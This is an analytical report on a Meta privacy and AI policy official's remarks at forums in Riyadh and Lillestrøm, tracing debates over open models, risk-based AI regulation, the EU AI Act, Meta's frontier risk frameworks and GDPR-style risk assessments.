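Her case for openness was mostly about cost. A small company that can't afford to train a large model can adapt a free one. In South Korea the week before, people had told her about a local company that used Llama to build a math tutor suited to the Korean curriculum. She also mentioned tools that gave women in India information on health care and child care. These examples don't measure the benefit, but the reasoning about cost is sound.

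Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, agreed about the benefits but said no one had a good definition of an open language model. Chris Albon described a much fuller kind of openness at the Wikimedia Foundation, which had more than 400 machine learning models in use and let anyone see its training code, evaluations and internal documentation. Meta disclosed less, and what it withheld matters for privacy and copyright because outsiders can test a model's weights but cannot easily find out whose words and pictures it was trained on. The Australian senators would ask Claybaugh about this in September.

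Isabella Hampton of the Future of Life Institute also wanted companies to decide case by case whether to open a model. But she called the methods for managing the risks of these systems "relatively immature" and wanted better ways to evaluate a model first. Until those exist, a case-by-case policy leaves a lot to the judgment of the company that wants to release the model.

On regulation, Zemlin thought the burden should fall on the companies that use open models in their products, much as airlines answer for safety even though air traffic systems run on open source software. Claybaugh largely agreed, but she "wouldn't say only on the downstream folks". She wanted each company to answer for what it could control. Meta knows how it trained Llama, for instance, while a hospital that builds a chatbot on Llama knows that patients will rely on it. She complained that governments were trying to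 regulate all AI the same way, open or closed, and ITU quotes her warning against "a kind of blanket approach to regulation".

### Riyadh: which risks are new

In December 2024 Claybaugh spoke at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, in a workshop that the International Chamber of Commerce organized on "risk-based" rules for AI. Under such rules, a company's duties grow with the danger its system poses. The moderator, Timea Suto, said that nearly everyone claimed to favor this approach but few agreed on what it meant, according to the captions in the forum's *WS98 Towards a global, risk-adaptive AI governance framework* (2024).

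Claybaugh first described how Meta had built its AI risk program on top of its privacy program. Whenever a team created or changed an AI feature, such as the Meta AI assistant, the company reviewed it to identify risks and applied measures to reduce them, as it already did with personal data.

Meta checked its language models at several stages, looking for personal data and copyrighted material before training and red-teaming the model afterward. Claybaugh said Meta was "going out of our way to not collect personal data" for these models and removed what it found. That is hard to reconcile with her evidence in Canberra three months earlier that Meta had trained AI on adults' public posts, since a post with someone's name or face in it is personal data. She may have been thinking only of data Meta gathered from elsewhere on the web.

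She then separated two kinds of worry about AI. The first was about the most advanced models, which some people feared humans might lose control of. She saw governments and companies converging on this issue, and noted that Meta had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House and in Seoul. The second was about what she called "bread-and-butter" AI, the ordinary systems that make decisions about people or offer them goods and services. She saw less agreement on these systems, even on whether the standards should be global or national.

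Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI, gave an example of why countries might differ. In Liverpool, three successive fences warn people away from the River Mersey. In Basel, thousands of people swim among the cargo ships every summer and would refuse to obey a ban.

Claybaugh judged proposed rules by marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what exists without it. Most countries already ban discrimination in jobs and housing, and many have laws on privacy and children's safety online. She wanted lawmakers to ask what was "net new" before adding more rules. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplication, but it is less helpful where AI makes an old offense harder to detect. For example, a rejected job applicant may not know that a program made the decision or why it rejected them.

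Privacy laws such as the GDPR, which are Claybaugh's own field, give people rights to see data about them, correct it and have it deleted. Claybaugh said companies might not be able to apply these rights to language models as they did elsewhere, and that the law had to deal with this real tension. A company can find and delete a customer's record in a database, but a language model has no such record because training spreads the influence of each document across a vast number of weights.

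Noura Alhakbani, a computer scientist at King Saud University, started from much the same fact but concluded that regulation should begin early, with the data. She compared training to baking a cake, where a cook can take an ingredient out before mixing but not after baking. If she is right, the difficulty Claybaugh described supports stricter rules before training as much as looser ones afterward.

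Claybaugh was blunter about the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and places strict duties on others it classes as high-risk. She said the EU had finalized it "in a frenzy" over generative AI and was only then working out what counted as prohibited or high-risk, while "the clock is ticking on compliance". Paloma Villa Mateos of the Spanish telecom company Telefónica made a similar complaint. EU officials had seven months to produce a code of practice under the Act, with thousands of people taking part.

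Schneider, who is Swiss, was more forgiving. He acknowledged that the standards bodies and the EU were struggling to turn the law into technical rules. But he was grateful that the EU had dared to try, since other countries could learn from its difficulties, and he added that "just letting everything go may not be the right thing, too".

Claybaugh closed by proposing "setting a floor" of common rules to which each country could add. The idea somewhat resembles the Cross-Border Privacy Rules she had once explained for the FTC, which also left national laws in place. She did not say how strict the common rules should be.

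### Lillestrøm: the argument for taking stock

Claybaugh made her fullest argument on June 25, 2025, in the main session on AI governance at the next Internet Governance Forum. Kathleen Ziemann of the German development agency GIZ, one of the moderators, opened with a long list of principles, declarations and laws and called the field blooming and fragmented.

Claybaugh agreed that there was "no lack of governance in this space", according to the Digital Watch transcript. She thought the trouble was that people did not agree on what the risks were. Some countries wanted to concentrate on innovation and others on safety, and scientists had not settled how to measure the dangers. She said Europe had regulated quickly and was running into problems, and she described a consensus among important European policymakers that "maybe we went too far". Many other countries were still looking for ways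 to adopt AI at all. She thought it was time to take stock, saying, "We've talked about risk. Can we talk about opportunity?" She also wanted more people in the conversation, "from little tech to big tech".

The first of these points is weaker than it seems, because many frameworks can exist without any of them having changed what companies do. Most of the items on Ziemann's list were voluntary, and Ziemann described the AI Act as the first legal framework for governing AI.

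Her account of Europe was partly right. Another panelist, Jovan Kurbalija of the Diplo Foundation, also thought the EU had probably gone too far, and had heard that Brussels was revisiting some provisions, including the use of computing power to define high-risk models. But "consensus" was too strong a word. The next morning Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission defended the Act on a panel with Claybaugh, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025). Heikkilä said that the Act regulated certain uses of AI rather than the technology, that by the Commission's estimate it left at least 80 percent of AI systems unaffected, and that without it Europe would have had a patchwork of national rules. Meta makes a similar argument for consistent privacy laws.

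Claybaugh cited Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which set out how the company would check its most advanced models for catastrophic risks, as an example of what companies were already doing. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates it to February 3, 2025. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level of risk, and would limit access to a "high" risk model while it reduced the danger, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*. On April 8, 2026, Meta replaced the framework with a longer version that adds the risk of losing control of an AI system, as it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, allows work on a "critical" model to continue if Meta has confirmed that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

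### Jhalak Kakkar's reply

Jhalak Kakkar, who directs the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, objected to the idea that the conversation should move on from risk to innovation. "I think it's creating a false sense of dichotomy," Kakkar said, arguing that governance and innovation had to go together from the start. Kakkar called for impact assessments, audits and supervised trials, which could be light, to identify unknown risks. Without them, Kakkar warned, countries might commit themselves to technology and discover its harms too late to do more than patch them.

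This was a strong reply because it began from Claybaugh's own premise. Disagreement about how to measure a risk is a reason to measure it better, but it doesn't settle whether a government should regulate less in the meantime.

The other moderator, Guilherme Canela of UNESCO, asked Claybaugh to respond. "I guess I would agree, to be provocative," she said. (The machine-generated summary published with the transcript credits the point about a false dichotomy to Claybaugh, but Kakkar made it.) Claybaugh said she did not want to ignore risk, but complained that international discussions of advanced generative AI had been mostly about safety and had become "overweighted in one direction", although there was no global consensus that the technology was inherently dangerous.

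Claybaugh and Kakkar disagreed less about the principle than about how much attention governments had already given to risk. Claybaugh thought it was too much, while Kakkar thought governments had barely begun to examine it.

Claybaugh then returned to existing law. Many of the harms people feared from AI, such as misinformation and dangers to children, predated ChatGPT, as did the laws on copyright, data use and safety. She wanted governments to ask whether those laws were fit for purpose "rather than seeking to regulate the technology". ConnectSafely quotes her as saying "rather than rushing to regulate the technology itself", which is milder, because someone who objects only to rushing might accept an AI law later. Her actual words suggest she preferred that governments not regulate the technology as such.

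Kakkar agreed that older laws were relevant but doubted they would be enough. Competition law long predated internet platforms, yet it was still poorly suited to companies that charged users nothing and grew stronger with every user they gained. Copyright law had a similar problem. In Kakkar's view, exceptions such as fair use were meant to let ordinary people draw on published knowledge, but large companies were now relying on them to train their models.

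The missing opt-out in Australia is another example of old laws fitting AI poorly. Claybaugh had said that governments should check those laws first, but she had not claimed they were adequate. Such a check may well lead to new legislation.

Kakkar also worried about harms that nobody was looking for yet. Fifteen years earlier, few people had foreseen what social media might do to children's mental health. Kakkar said that companies often kept quiet about harms they knew of and had never been good at regulating themselves, so outside regulators were necessary.

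Meta's framework does little to answer this objection. The 2026 version covers a danger only if it is catastrophic, could not occur without general-purpose AI, and is either immediate or cannot be remedied. Meta says that gradual harms may fall outside the framework and that it handles them through other processes. A slow effect on children would be one such harm. Meta's own executives also decide which level of risk a model has reached.

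Claybaugh did not directly answer the point about self-regulation. Later in the session, she conceded that systems that help decide who gets a job or a service need extra requirements, such as human involvement or openness about how decisions are made. In Riyadh, she had called these everyday uses of AI the harder problem.

Anna, from the Mexican digital rights group R3D, objected more sharply that the panel was treating AI's risks as hypothetical when people were already suffering from them. She asked how Meta could regulate itself when, by her account, it had not properly assessed how its large data centers affected nearby communities. Claybaugh acknowledged that AI would need a lot of energy but said she couldn't speak to decisions about data centers.

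### Risk assessments on the model of privacy law

The session's most specific proposal came from an audience member, Diane Hewitt-Mills, who runs a data protection office that reviews other organizations' compliance. She suggested that companies using AI should document its existing and foreseeable risks and find ways to offset them, with an independent overseer. Digital Watch's *AI governance debated at IGF 2025* (2025) reports that Claybaugh argued for transparency in risk assessments, and the summary with the transcript describes her as advocating auditable ones. Claybaugh did support both, but she was endorsing Hewitt-Mills's idea and had not raised it herself.

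She restated the proposal as a risk assessment that would be "objective and transparent and auditable in some fashion", and said the GDPR and many other data protection laws had the same structure. Under the GDPR, a company that plans a high-risk use of personal data must first assess the danger to people and work out how to reduce it. It must also be able to show that it has complied. A regulator can demand the records, order changes and impose fines. Claybaugh called this approach "proven and durable", expected AI regulation to take a similar form, and noted that the AI Act already proposed essentially the same thing.

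Her background in privacy probably influenced this answer. The FTC, where she had worked on enforcement, often requires outside assessments in its consent orders, and Meta had built its AI reviews on its privacy reviews. But the approach also suits Meta commercially. As Claybaugh pointed out, companies already have the staff and procedures for it, so extending them to AI would cost less than adopting an unfamiliar system.

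She did not say exactly who would do the checking, referring only to "some set of external parties", and she did not mention penalties. The GDPR's assessments matter because a regulator enforces them. She also left open which risks the companies would have to assess, and there was little agreement about those risks.

To get around the second problem, Canela suggested that companies did not all have to accept the same list of risks, as long as each told the public what it considered a risk and what it was doing about it. Claybaugh replied that this was tricky for a company that releases open models, because it cannot see or predict how others will use them. That is true, and it is a good reason not to make Meta report on other companies' products, but Meta can still publish its own tests and its reasons for releasing a model.

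Meta has since promised roughly that. In its 2026 framework, it commits to publishing a report with each frontier model it releases, open or closed, covering its risk assessment, test results and why it decided to go ahead. It can redact trade secrets, and it brings in external experts only "where appropriate". So the reports should provide much of the transparency Canela asked for, but not the independent oversight Hewitt-Mills wanted.

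### The morning after

Claybaugh's panel with Heikkilä took place on June 26, 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). The moderator, Yoichi Iida, introduced her as "director of privacy and AI policy". A day earlier, Ziemann had called her director of privacy policy, so it is unclear whether Meta had changed her title or Iida was describing her work.

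She spoke more about what to do with existing rules than about whether to regulate. She said governments should connect their frameworks instead of writing more of them, because diverging rules hurt companies whose technology crosses borders. According to the Internet Governance Forum captions, she suggested that international bodies build policy toolkits for countries that want to adopt AI, that someone collect the many existing tests and benchmarks in one place, and that scientists keep working together on the evidence, including through the United Nations' planned scientific panel on AI.

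Heikkilä agreed about the panel and about avoiding duplication. Abhishek Singh, of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, also wanted action instead of more talk, but he saw a different obstacle. A few companies in a few countries controlled the most powerful AI, and researchers in poorer countries could not get the computing power to compete. Free model weights only partly solve this, since people still need computers to run and adapt them.

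No later public appearance by Claybaugh has come to light, though she may well have spoken elsewhere since.
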